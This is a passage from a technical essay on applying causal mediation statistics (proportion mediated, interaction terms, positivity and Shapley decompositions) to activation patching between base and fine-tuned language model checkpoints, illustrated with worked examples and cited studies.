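|TE - DE| / |TE| = 1 + |DE| / |TE|

which is always above 1. For Apertus, a direct effect of 0.46 gives 1 + 0.46/0.47 = 198%, and one of 0.16 gives 134%, as in the table. The paper's authors had preregistered a statistic built on this ratio before they noticed the problem, which statisticians had described decades earlier.

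R is the ratio of the indirect effect to the total effect, which epidemiologists call the proportion mediated (VanderWeele, 2016, *Mediation Analysis*). *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* (Sium, Shafee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this ratio is negative. A program that discouraged high school football players from using steroids lowered their intention to use them by 0.139 overall. But it also increased the number of reasons they had for using steroids, which raised the intention by 0.042. The proportion mediated is therefore 0.042 / -0.139, or -30%. This number correctly describes a path that works against the program, but it isn't a share of the program's effect.

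With several mediators, the percentages can be even larger. In an invented example from the same paper, a treatment raises a health risk by 0.60 through blood pressure, lowers it by 0.55 through inflammation, and raises it by 0.10 directly. The total effect is 0.15, so the proportions are 400%, -367% and 67%. They sum to 100% even though they are not shares of the total effect.

In medicine, a proportion outside 0 to 100% can also come from confounding. VanderWeele describes a trial of therapy for depression in which patients who received therapy also took more antidepressants. A simple analysis suggested that the antidepressants made depression worse, probably because patients in more difficult circumstances were more likely to take them. This apparent harm made the direct effect of therapy look larger than its total effect.

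A patching study can rule out this explanation because the researcher sets the mediator. The remaining explanations are opposing effects, random error, and a response to an unfamiliar state. The last is plausible for the Apertus hybrid that scored -0.50, because it gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 39%, compared with 68% for the base model and 83% for the SFT model.

### A small total effect in the denominator

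In Laubrock's control judgment, a small total effect makes a small difference look large. The two OLMo 2 checkpoints differed by only 0.04 in d′ on the factual statements. The hybrid furthest outside their range missed it by 0.08, so its d′ was almost indistinguishable from theirs. Its recovered fraction, however, is either 300% or -200%, depending on which side of the range it fell.

Random error makes this worse. Sium and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets of 500 observations each, with a direct effect of 0.40 and an indirect effect of -0.38, so the true total effect was 0.02 and the true proportion mediated was -19. Estimates of that proportion ranged from about -13,800 to 24,300, and half lay outside the range -10.7 to 8.6. When the indirect effect was 0.20 and the total effect was 0.60, every estimate was between 0.17 and 0.56.

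An estimate just above 100% may therefore be only weak evidence that the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. *Intrinsic functional connectivity brain networks mediate effect of age on sociability* reports a proportion mediated of 1.19, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 4.28. The indirect effect was -0.22. The direct effect was 0.03, but its interval ran from -0.21 to 0.26, so the data don't show that it opposed the indirect effect.

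The Apertus fractions are also imprecise. The drop in d′ from the base model to the final version of Apertus, which scored the same as the SFT version, has a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.71. Dividing the indirect effect of 0.93 by these limits gives 372% and 131%. This range is only a rough guide, because the indirect effect has its own error and both quantities use the base model's score.

Some patching studies avoid the ratio for this reason. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) plots one of its controls in logits because the clean and corrupted scores were so close that small fluctuations would have produced very large percentages. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) puts percentages in an appendix and mainly reports how often the patched model still ranks the right text above the wrong one. That measure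 stays between 0 and 1, but it depends on a threshold, as judged answers do.

### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

A researcher with many prompts can compute R for each prompt and average the results, or average the scores first and compute a single R. The two methods can disagree widely, as in this invented example:

| | Total effect | Effect of the patch | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 10 | 5 | 50% |
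| Prompt B | 0.5 | 2 | 400% |
| Average | 5.25 | 3.5 | 225% or 67% |

The average of the two ratios is 225%, while the ratio of the two averages is 3.5 / 5.25, or 67%. If prompt B's total effect were -0.5 instead, its R would be -400%. The average of the ratios would fall to -175%, while the ratio of the averages would rise only to 74%.

The ratio of averages is itself a weighted average of the prompts' fractions:

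R = sum of (TE_i × R_i) / sum of TE_i

Here i stands for a prompt. The ratio of averages gives more weight to prompts on which the checkpoints differ a lot, whereas an average of ratios counts every prompt equally, including those where the denominator is close to zero. The ratio of averages is usually safer, and it matches the decomposition of averaged scores into PIE, PDE and INT. It can still fail if large positive and negative total effects cancel across prompts.

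Papers use both methods under similar names. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) patches between checkpoints to study whether a model describes itself as having become "safer" or "riskier". It reports the mean of the recovery rates over 500 pairs of prompt templates and both patching directions. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) also averages ratios, but its denominators average 10 to 13 logits, which makes extreme ratios less likely.

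*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that how much of GPT-2's behavior the names circuit seemed to reproduce depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing. Some prompts scored far above 100% and others below zero, so a good average partly reflected errors that canceled out. Laubrock's fractions don't depend on this order, because d′ is defined only for a set of texts.

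### When to leave out the percentage

Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021), in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, reviewed 174 epidemiological studies, of which 65 reported a proportion mediated. They advise against reporting it when there are fewer than 500 participants, when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, or when the effects are too small to matter. In these cases, they recommend reporting the indirect effect with a confidence interval instead. The software package *manymome* follows part of this advice by computing the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign.

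The threshold of 500 comes from simulations of ordinary mediation studies and doesn't carry over directly to patching, where a researcher can measure all four scores on the same prompts. A percentage is useful only if the total effect is large compared with its error. If the total effect's confidence interval comes close to zero, the percentage is unstable and adds no information to the raw scores.

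Sium and colleagues propose two measures that always stay between 0 and 1. The mediated magnitude share is |IE| / (|DE| + |IE|), where IE is the indirect effect and DE is the direct effect. The degree of suppression is 1 - |TE| / (|DE| + |IE|), where TE is the total effect. It is the fraction of the combined magnitude that cancels out. In the steroid example, the mediated magnitude share is 0.19 and the degree of suppression is 0.38.

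These measures are more stable, but the analyst must still choose which effect includes the interaction. For Apertus, the TIE of -0.63 and the PDE of 0.16 give the early layers a magnitude share of 80%. Using the PIE of -0.93 and the late layers' effect of 0.46 on SFT state gives 67%. Sium and colleagues also warn that the measures hide the signs of the effects and change if an analyst divides a path differently, so they recommend reporting the effects as well.

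### Where in the prompt the difference lies

The mediator can also be the states at some positions of the prompt. Laubrock exchanged the states at different groups of positions to see which groups carried the effect of fine-tuning.

In one version of the prompt, the question came before the text and only a short answer cue followed it. The base version of Apertus then scored 0.36 and the SFT version -0.19. These are the changes in d′ after an exchange at layer 16:

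| States exchanged | SFT states into base model | Base states into SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| Question before the text | +0.19 | +0.29 |
| Text | -0.05 | +0.12 |
| Answer cue after the text | -0.23 | +0.63 |
| Sum of the three | -0.09 | +1.04 |
| All positions together | -0.53 | +0.69 |

The separate effects sum to about a sixth of the joint effect in one direction and one and a half times it in the other. Patching the question's SFT states into the base model raised its score, although fine-tuning as a whole lowered the score. Laubrock concludes that the groups of positions contribute jointly, much as the heads in the GPT-2 circuit did.

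The result was much clearer with the usual prompt, where the question follows the text. At layer 16, importing the SFT model's states at the text positions left the base version of Apertus at 0.43, while importing the SFT model's states from after the text reduced the score to -0.42. In the other direction, the base model's states at the text positions left the SFT model at -0.11, while those from after the text raised the score to 0.41. The fractions for the positions after the text are 181% and 96%. They are poor estimates of a share, but the contrast with the text positions is strong evidence about where the effect is located.

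The sweep over layers supports this. From layer 14 onward in Apertus, exchanging the text states had no effect in either direction, and the difference came from the positions after the text, as in OLMo 2. Near the top of Apertus, the base model's states restored the SFT model only partly, but exchanging all positions did little better.

The pattern also held at layer 16 on short chat messages, where fine-tuning had made Apertus worse and OLMo 2 better. Exchanging the text states changed d′ by at most 0.04. Patching in the SFT states after the text moved d′ from -0.23 to -0.75 in Apertus, whose SFT version scored -0.73, and from -0.07 to 0.34 in OLMo 2, whose SFT version scored 0.38. The positions after the text therefore carried the effect of training whether it helped or harmed the judgment.

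In the lower layers, the text states of Apertus carried part of the change, unlike those of OLMo 2. Up to layer 12, importing them into the base model transferred between 22% and 46% of the change. Like other activation patches, these exchanges show where the difference is at a given depth, but not which earlier computation produced it.

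## Whether a patched state is one the model could have: the consistency assumption

The Apertus hybrid that scored -0.50 may have fallen so far below both parent models because its late layers received a state unlike any they normally process. Every patch between checkpoints carries this risk, and we can't rule it out from the four scores. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a patch works perfectly on a component that normally has no effect.

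Suppose a layer receives four numbers and computes

y = h1 - h2 + h3/2 + h4/2

On every natural input h1 equals h2, so the two cancel and only h3 and h4 affect the output. The recipient's numbers are (1, 1, 1, 1), which give y = 1, and the donor's are (3, 3, -1, -1), which give y = -1. Copying only h2 into the recipient gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes y to -1, the donor's score, so R is 100%. The reverse patch also gives 100%, so there is no interaction, and all four scores look normal.

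Copying only h1 instead would move y to 3, for an R of -100%, which should alert a researcher who tried it. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in real models, but the example shows that the problem is the combination of values. The model ordinarily produces 3 for h2 and 1 for h1, but never both together.

### What the rules require of a network

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2009) show in *Conceptual issues concerning mediation, interventions and composition* that counterfactual definitions of direct and indirect effects generalize those of the older regression approach. These definitions rely on composition, Y(t, M(t)) = Y(t), and on consistency, which means that if a patient receives treatment t and has mediator value m, the observed outcome is Y(t, m). Consistency can fail in people because a treatment may work differently for those who choose it than for those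 assigned to it, as Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022) mention in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*.

A neural network satisfies both rules almost trivially. Its later layers compute the same function of their inputs whether the model produced those inputs or a researcher inserted them. That is why Zhou got exactly the original logits after patching a model's own state back into it. Pearl argues in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals rather than an assumption. That view fits a network well because all of its equations are known.

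However, consistency applies only to values that occur. Under this assumption, if the base model produces the state m on some prompt, patching in m has the same effect as m arising there. If the base model never produces M1 alongside the rest of its state, there is no natural run to compare with the patched one.

Statisticians call this separate assumption positivity. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a health program helps people with bipolar disorder, and the mediator is how effectively they use medical services, on a scale from 0 to 5. Estimating the program's effect if everyone scored 5 requires that some patients in every relevant group actually score 5. If a group has no such patients, the data contain none of its outcomes at 5, and any estimate for it is an extrapolation. The problem in patching that people loosely call a failure of consistency is therefore closer to a failure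 of positivity.

When positivity fails in a medical study, researchers can't estimate the effect without further assumptions. Patching still produces a number, because the later layers' weights define an output for every possible vector. But training shaped those weights only on the states that occurred during training, so the output for any other state is an extrapolation. Y(0, M1) is then exact for the hybrid but may not correspond to anything the base model does on any prompt.

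A researcher who claims that the base model already had the mechanism for a behavior needs evidence that the patch makes that mechanism operate normally. Someone who only wants to edit a model has little need for this evidence.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues prove that copying some coordinates of one natural state into another will usually produce unnatural states if one tries enough pairs. Suppose the natural states fill a disk of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disk, about 1.4r from the center. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes avoid this. Patching a subset of neurons, as in the safety-neuron experiment, mixes coordinates in this way.

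They also measured the distance between natural and altered states in language models for three common techniques, one of which adds the average difference between two conditions. In all three, the altered states were further from the natural ones than a comparable set of natural states was. Each intervention took place within a single model, so the measurements don't show how large the distances are for patches between checkpoints.

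Distance alone does little to show whether a patch is misleading. A departure is harmless for many purposes if the later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues define the behavioral null-space of a function ψ, over a set of states X, as all vectors v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

If ψ is everything after the patched layer, adding such a vector leaves the output unchanged. It can still change activations at the layers in between, so it may undermine a claim about layer 20 without affecting a claim about the output.

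A departure is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three units whose outputs add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. There are two natural states of class A and two of class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to each B state gives these results:

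| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B states now count as class A. In case 1, however, the change comes entirely through unit 3, which no natural state activates. A researcher who looked only at the score would conclude that the intervention had reproduced the normal mechanism.

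As a test, Grant and colleagues move the altered state to the nearest point between the two natural A states. The score falls to zero, which they take to confirm that the unnatural part caused the effect. But the nearest point is the midpoint, which scores zero even though both A states score above zero. The test would also cancel the effect in case 2, which came through the normally active unit 1. An average of natural states can itself be unnatural, so a patch that works in the ordinary way can fail the test.

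Some harmful changes stay dormant until the context changes. In an extended version of this network, the network classifies the altered B state as class A until an unrelated context value exceeds 0.75, and then as a third class, C. It never switches natural states to C while the context value is below 1. A patch that makes medical answers safer could likewise have side effects that appear only in longer conversations or on other topics, and no finite set of prompts can rule them all out.

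The proposed remedy applies to methods that learn which directions to patch. It adds a penalty during learning that pulls each patched state toward an average of natural states with the intended combination of properties. In a synthetic task, using this penalty alone reduced the distance from natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. When the researchers transferred the learned directions to other classes, smaller distances were associated with higher accuracy. The penalty discourages both harmless and harmful departures from natural states, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell them apart.

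The remedy would be difficult to extend to two checkpoints. A plain cross-model patch involves no learned directions, and the penalty requires natural recipient states with the intended properties. Such states may not exist if the base model never shows the new behavior.

### The subspace illusion

The concern about hidden pathways became prominent in 2023, when Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in patches of a single direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x, which is 1 or -1. Its three neurons have the values (x, x, 0), and the output is the first neuron plus twice the third. The second neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the third could affect the output but is always 0.

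Patching the direction (0, 1, 1) from the input -1 into the input 1 changes (1, 1, 0) into (1, 0, -1), and the output becomes 1 - 2 = -1. The patch recovers 100% of the difference without changing the first neuron, which normally determines the output. It succeeds because the direction combines the second neuron, which carries the information, with the third, which affects the output.

The researchers found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. Patching the whole layer slightly helped the right answer, while patching only that direction hurt it about three times as much.

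Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. They attributed the cases found in practice to the training and evaluation procedure. A useful direction in a real model will often include a part that does not affect later layers, so the presence of such a part does not prove an illusion. But if patching the direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole component, that is still a good reason to suspect one.

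Most cross-model studies replace entire heads, neurons or layers, so they don't search for a direction that happens to work. Their patches can still activate dormant parts of the recipient. Suppose fine-tuning makes the model write to a direction that never varies in the base model, although the base model's later layers would respond if it did. A patch from the aligned model into the base model then works through a pathway that the base model never uses.

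I would not call that an illusion if the aligned model produces the behavior through the same pathway. The patch would then have shown how training drew on an unused capacity of the base model. I would worry about a pathway that is active in the hybrid but in neither checkpoint.

### A well-fitted translation that failed

A patch can fail even when the patched-in state closely resembles the model's own. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tried to transfer the intermediate state of one open model, Pythia-160M, to the larger Pythia-410M. Because the models differ in size and were trained separately, Zhang and Xin fitted a linear map from layer 8 of the smaller model to layer 16 of the larger one. The mapped states pointed in almost the same direction as the larger model's own, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97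 (1 means identical directions).

They then inserted the translated states while the larger model answered 396 questions that each required several steps of reasoning:

| State at layer 16 of the larger model | Answers containing the right word or phrase |
|---|---|
| Its own, without a patch | 8.8% |
| Its own, patched back in | 8.8% |
| Its own plus a small translated vector | 9.3% |
| Translated | 0.3% |
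| Translated and rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Translated from a different question | 0.6% |
| Random vector of the usual length | 0.0% |

Adding a translated vector gave a small gain that was within the margin of error. Replacing the state destroyed performance. The translated vectors were about 80 times too short because the map had learned to match only directions, but correcting their length hardly helped.

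Translated states from the wrong question did about as well as those from the right one. The map therefore seems to have lost nearly all the question-specific information that the larger model needed, despite the similarity of 0.97. The similarity may be high because states at the same layer share a large component on all questions, which would make even unrelated states look similar. Comparing each translated state with the larger model's state on a different question would test this.

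The experiment shows that a high cosine similarity is poor evidence that a recipient model can use a patched state. It covers only one pair of models at one depth, and the larger model answered only about 35 questions correctly without a patch, so it doesn't show that activation transfer is impossible.

### Does a shared lineage solve the problem?

An aligned model starts as a copy of its base model, so activations can be patched between them without being translated first. This is a strong reason to expect fewer failures than with the two Pythia models, and the experiments support it. Matching the coordinates of base and instruction-tuned models by rotation barely changed Zhou's interaction. In *Representational Inertia*, clean states removed misalignment, but noise of the same size did not.

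Even when the models share coordinates, so that a direction means roughly the same thing in both, the recipient may never produce values as large as the patched ones, or in the same combination. Suppose a signal for "refuse this request" ranges from 0 to 1 in the base model and reaches 3 after training. The base model's later layers may respond steadily as the signal rises to 1 but hardly respond to further increases. Patching the aligned model's value into the base model would then understate the effect the signal can have in the aligned model, even though the coordinates match.

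The risk probably also depends on the direction of the patch. When fine-tuning begins, the later layers receive exactly the base model's states, and the states they receive then change gradually. But the base model's training never included the aligned model's states. Base-to-aligned patches may therefore be safer, at least after light fine-tuning. Long or intensive fine-tuning could remove this advantage, since nothing requires the aligned model's later layers to keep handling the base model's states well.

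### Versions of the treatment

Consistency has another part, which concerns the treatment rather than the mediator. If "surgery" can mean an operation by any of three surgeons with different skills, a patient has no single outcome under surgery. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for the outcome when someone receives treatment a by means k. The usual notation Y(a) is safe if

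Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for all versions k and k′

This can hold for one outcome and fail for another.

"Aligned" has many versions in this sense, because training can differ in data, objectives, learning rates and number of stages. Two recipes could produce the same refusal rate but quite different internal changes, so the versions might be interchangeable for the total effect but not for the PIE. The interactions vary widely among Zhou's seven descendants of one base model, which shows how much the choice of recipe can matter.

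A comparison of two particular checkpoints doesn't have this problem. In the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, VanderWeele (2018) proposes that an intervention is well defined if it gives each individual a unique outcome or distribution of outcomes. A saved checkpoint, a prompt, a patching rule and a readout together meet this standard. The problem arises when a paper generalizes from a particular checkpoint to alignment, for example by claiming that alignment acts in the middle layers.

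VanderWeele and Hernan discuss two ways to handle versions of a treatment. A researcher can treat each version as a separate treatment, which suits an audit of a single released model, or average over the versions that people would actually receive, as a patient who can't choose the surgeon might. A general claim about alignment needs an average over a stated population of training runs. Random seeds alone can make a large difference, as they did in Zhou's experiment with arbitrary codes.

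The chat template adds a version that the experimenter chooses. Giving both models the same text keeps the effect of the format out of the total effect, but either choice of format can create a problem. With the template, the base model may have to process markers it never saw in training, so its state could be unusual even before a patch. Without it, the aligned model runs outside its normal format. Repeating the experiment in more than one format would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

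The patch itself can also have versions, such as the prompt-only and held patches that gave different results in the misalignment experiments.

### Checks that a study can run

No single check establishes that a patched state works normally, but several can rule out particular failures:

| Check | What a good result makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| Patch the recipient's own state back in | Errors in the patching code |
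| Align the coordinates, and try noise and states from unrelated text | Mismatched coordinates, or an effect that any disturbance would produce |
| Compare the patched state with the recipient's natural states | A large departure from its usual range |
| Add the unusual part of the patched state to natural states | An effect that comes from the unusual part |
| Look for neurons active in the hybrid but in neither checkpoint | A hidden pathway |
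| Test other topics and longer conversations | Side effects in those contexts |
| Patch from a prompt on which the recipient already shows the behavior | Dependence on a state that the recipient can't produce |

The comparison with natural states should cover combinations of values as well as each value separately. In the example with h1 and h2, every number in the patched state was within its normal range. The comparison also needs a baseline, such as the distance between two sets of natural states, because states vary from prompt to prompt even without a patch.

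Grant and colleagues give a procedure for testing the unusual part of a patched state. The researcher finds the natural states nearest to the patched one, computes the main directions in which they vary, and removes the part of the patched state that lies along those directions. The researcher then adds the remainder to many natural states to see whether it affects the output. If it never does, the unusual part is probably harmless. The result is approximate because it depends on how many neighbors and directions the researcher uses and on which states the test includes.

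Newly active neurons are easy to find when inactive neurons output exactly zero. Many current models use smoother activation functions, so the researcher has to choose a threshold and compare the hybrid's activity with the normal range in both checkpoints.

The last check in the table would be especially useful for testing claims that training reused an existing mechanism. A base model may refuse a harmful request if its prompt includes several examples of refusals. A researcher could save the model's state on that prompt, patch it into the same model on a prompt without the examples, and compare the effect with that of patching in the aligned model's state. If both patches raise the refusal rate and activate the same later neurons, the aligned state probably acts like one that the base model can produce. If only the aligned state has these effects, training may have created a signal that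 the base model can respond to but doesn't produce, or the example prompt may have caused refusals through another causal path.

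## Averaging both patching directions to make shares add up

An interaction makes the two patching directions give different fractions, even when the recipient responds normally to an imported state. A researcher who wants one number per component can average them, as *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* does. For a single component, this average equals the Shapley value from game theory.

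### Asking a model whether it became riskier

Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, such as customer support, sometimes accidentally weakens its safety training. The August 2026 study tests whether the fine-tuned model can describe this side effect. The researchers collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B-it. A judge model scored their answers to 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, and the researchers compared the scores with the original models' to see whether each version had become safer or riskier in each category.

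They then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of added weights that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions such as "How did your safety behavior change for fraud and social engineering?" A standard adapter receives only each layer's input, while theirs also receives, separately, whatever fine-tuning added to the layer's output. On models and categories that were both new, their adapter averaged 41.3% across several measures of accuracy, compared with 35.3% for the standard one. When only the models were new, the two almost tied, at 52.1% and 51.9%.

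To find where in the model the judgment is computed, the researchers chose 10 pairs of fine-tuned models. In each pair, one model had become safer and the other riskier in the same category, and both gave the right answer to all 50 wordings of the question. Neither model in a pair is a base model, but the formulas for the four runs apply to any two checkpoints. Both models were given the same question and the same start of an answer, "I became slightly". The score was the log-probability of "safer" minus that of "riskier". The researchers patched in both directions for each of the 500 combinations of pair and wording, then averaged all the recovered fractions.

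The average was highest for MLPs in late layers, just after the model has read "slightly". Within those MLPs, patching what the original weights computed had more effect than patching what the adapters added. Both models in a pair have the same original weights, so the outputs of those weights can differ only because their inputs differ, which means they carry a difference that arose earlier in the computation.

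### The average as a two-player game

In a cooperative game, every group of players produces some value, and the problem is how to divide the value that all the players produce together. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes the Shapley value as the only division that satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to the total. A player who adds nothing to any group must get nothing, and players who contribute equally to every group must get equal shares. If two games are added together, each player's share must be the sum of their shares in the two games.

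To compute it, one lets the players join one at a time, records how much the value rises when each joins, and averages over all possible orders. In a patching study, the players are the mediator and the rest of the network, and a player joins by switching from the base model's version to the aligned model's. There are only two orders:

Mediator joins first: Y(0, M1) - Y(0, M0) = PIE

Mediator joins second: Y(1, M1) - Y(1, M0) = TIE = PIE + INT

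The mediator's Shapley value is the average of these, PIE + INT/2. Dividing by the total effect gives

(PIE + INT/2) / TE

which is the average of the aligned-to-base and base-to-aligned fractions. By the same steps, the rest of the network gets (PDE + INT/2) / TE. The two shares sum to one because PIE + PDE + INT = TE. They also sum to one after averaging over prompts, since they do so on each prompt.

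Many other divisions also sum to one. A researcher could credit the mediator with PIE + λ × INT and the rest with PDE + (1 - λ) × INT, for any λ. An aligned-to-base patch corresponds to λ = 0 and a base-to-aligned patch to λ = 1. Averaging sets λ to one half, which follows from the axiom about equal players because neither player can produce any of the interaction without the other. This choice is a convention for dividing credit, and no measurement of the model could confirm or refute it.

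### The same percentage for opposite structures

The earlier synergy and redundancy scores show what the average leaves out:

| | Synergy (0, 2, 1, 10) | Redundancy (0, 9, 9, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| R, aligned-to-base | 20% | 90% |
| R, base-to-aligned | 90% | 10% |
| Average for the mediator | 55% | 50% |
| Average for the rest | 45% | 50% |
| INT / TE | 70% | -80% |

Replacing the aligned model's activation with the base model's removes 9 of the aligned model's 10 points in the synergy case but only 1 in the redundancy case, even though the two mediators have similar averages (55% and 50%). Someone who wants to remove the behavior needs to know which case applies, and can't predict from the average how much the replacement will remove.

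For Zhou's five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, averaging gives the early layers 68% of the effect and the late layers 32%, the midpoint between the 15% the late layers add on base state and the 49% they add on instruction-tuned state. Averaging can still leave fractions below 0% or above 100%, which are not shares even though they sum to 100%. For the Apertus hybrids with eight exchanged layers, the early layers get 166% of the drop in d′ and the late layers get -66%.

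### Shapley values for many components

The average makes one component and its own remainder add up, but it does not do this for a list of components. The averages for the two heads in sequence, for example, still sum to 200%. To get shares that sum to one across a list, a researcher has to treat all the components as players in a single game. With K players, the Shapley value of player k is

φ_k = sum over groups C without k of [|C|! (K - |C| - 1)! / K!] × [v(C and k) - v(C)]

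Here v(C) is the score when the players in C have switched, and |C| is the number of players in C. The factor in front is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the players in C switch before k.

The number of runs doubles with each added component, because every combination of components needs its own run. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) applies the formula to LEADER, the liraglutide trial discussed earlier. It divides the ways patients can move between health states into seven groups, which requires 2^7 = 128 scenarios. The 26 heads of the GPT-2 names circuit would need about 67 million runs per prompt, and all 144 heads would need about 2 × 10^43. A researcher can instead sample random orders of the heads, which takes about 144 runs per order and prompt but adds sampling error.

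The researcher also has to decide whether unswitched components can respond to the switched ones or stay at their base values. In the example of two heads in sequence, if the later head can respond to the earlier one, switching either head alone produces the whole effect, so each gets 50%. If the researcher holds every unswitched head at its base value, switching the earlier head alone has no effect, and the later head gets 100%.

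The mediator's share also depends on how we group the rest of the network. Suppose we divide the rest of the network in the synergy case into two parts, A and B. A adds 1 point by itself, B adds none, and the 7 points of interaction appear only when the mediator, A and B have all switched. The Shapley value then divides the 7 points equally among the mediator, A and B, so the mediator's share falls from 55% to (2 + 7/3) / 10, or 43%, even though the model and the four original scores haven't changed.

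### Switching components in a fixed order

A sequential decomposition uses just one order. For a mediator L that affects a later mediator M, Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that switches first the direct path, then L (including its effect through M), and finally the remaining effect of the treatment on M. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the three effects always sum to the total effect. Each effect is the amount that its change adds when the changes are made in this order.

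Switching the paths in a different order usually gives different answers. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* counts 24 valid decompositions for two ordered mediators, one for each order of switching the four paths from treatment to outcome. One path goes through neither mediator, two go through one mediator each, and one goes through both. With three mediators, there are eight paths and 40,320 orders.

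The order may make little difference in practice. The same paper analyzes data on 1,275 men in the Russian city of Izhevsk, where heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg. The part of this effect that came through a liver enzyme alone was between 2.85 and 3.10 mmHg in all eight versions. Interactions were weak, so any one of the 24 decompositions would have supported the same conclusions.

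The paper also suggests averaging over all 24 orders in which the four paths can be switched. For each path, the effect of switching it first and the effect of switching it last each get a weight of 1/4, and the six versions in between get 1/12 each. These are the Shapley weights for four players. The paper recommends also reporting how much the versions vary, since the average hides this. With one mediator there are only two versions, and the difference between them is INT.

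The layer profiles from earlier sections are also sequential decompositions, since each rise is the effect of switching one more layer. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares sequential decomposition with Shapley values for explaining why an outcome differs between two datasets. Following the causal order requires K estimates for K mechanisms, while Shapley values require 2^(K+1). According to the paper, the sequential method ignores how the effect of one change depends on which others have already been made.

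In the invented ten-layer model with changes in layers 4 and 8, a layer profile attributes the whole behavior to one of the two layers, and which one depends on the patching direction. Shapley values assign 50% to each layer, which removes the dependence on order, but the split is the same whether both layers are needed or either is enough.

Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer one order. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) considers genes that affect an outcome both directly and through a second variable. Counting the genes first credits them with their whole effect, including the indirect part, whereas averaging over both orders credits some of that effect to the second variable. Counting the genes first makes sense if the question is about original causes. Fine-tuning, however, usually changes early and late layers together. Early layers run first, but that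 doesn't tell us which layers' changes to count first.

### Leaving the interaction whole

The simplest alternative is to report the PIE, the PDE and INT separately. This takes the same four runs as the average, and INT measures how much of the effect requires both the new activation and the rest of the aligned model. In the redundancy case, INT is negative, which is also a sign that the terms should not be treated as shares.

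VanderWeele's four-way decomposition (2014) also keeps INT whole, and divides the PDE in two. Its formulas, as given in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, use a fixed mediator value m*, such as zero:

CDE = Y(1, m*) - Y(0, m*)

INTref = PDE - CDE

TE = CDE + INTref + INT + PIE

CDE is the controlled direct effect, and INTref is the reference interaction from the earlier example of the head that detects harmful requests. Suppose that setting the activation to zero in the synergy case gives a score of -1 in both checkpoints. CDE is then 0, because without this component's output the rest of the aligned model does no better than the rest of the base model. The total effect is 0 + 1 + 7 + 2 = 10.

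The four-way version is useful for a component that training left unchanged but that the model started to use, such as the head that detects harmful requests. The average for that head is 0%, but the reference interaction shows its role. This version requires two more runs per prompt and an arbitrary choice of m*, which may put the model in an unnatural state. If m* is the base model's own value, the reference interaction is zero and the four terms reduce to three.

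### Should researchers divide the interaction?

Dividing the interaction gives researchers a single score for ranking hundreds of heads, and shares that sum to one are easier to compare between models. The average also treats both checkpoints alike and is less likely than a one-way patch to miss a component that matters in only one direction. In the GPT-2 names circuit, the induction head L5H5 had a PIE of only 0.020 logits but a TIE of 1.082. Its average of 0.551 would be large enough to notice.

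For one mediator, the average, PIE + INT/2, is also the expected change in the score when a researcher tosses a coin to choose the base or aligned model as the surroundings, then changes the activation from M0 to M1. This is a reasonable measure of importance for someone who doesn't know which surroundings the component will have. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* also interprets the one-mediator average as the result of a randomized experiment, but its authors know of no similarly intuitive interpretation for two or more mediators.

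Some researchers argue against splitting the interaction because it is often the most informative part of the result. Ikram and VanderWeele object to treating it as a statistical nuisance. In their acid reflux example, the whole effect is interaction, so averaging would assign 50% to the damage to the esophagus and 50% to everything else the reflux does. But preventing the damage, or stopping the reflux after the damage had occurred, would prevent all of the excess cancer, rather than the 50% we would predict from either share.

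Following Ikram and VanderWeele, Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose using INT as a diagnostic for language models. Averaging the two directions can erase the differences that INT reveals. In the names circuit, the Name Mover L9H6 and the backup head L10H10 have nearly equal averages, 0.306 and 0.297 logits. But L9H6 helps by 1.085 logits in one direction and hurts by 0.473 in the other, while L10H10 helps in both.

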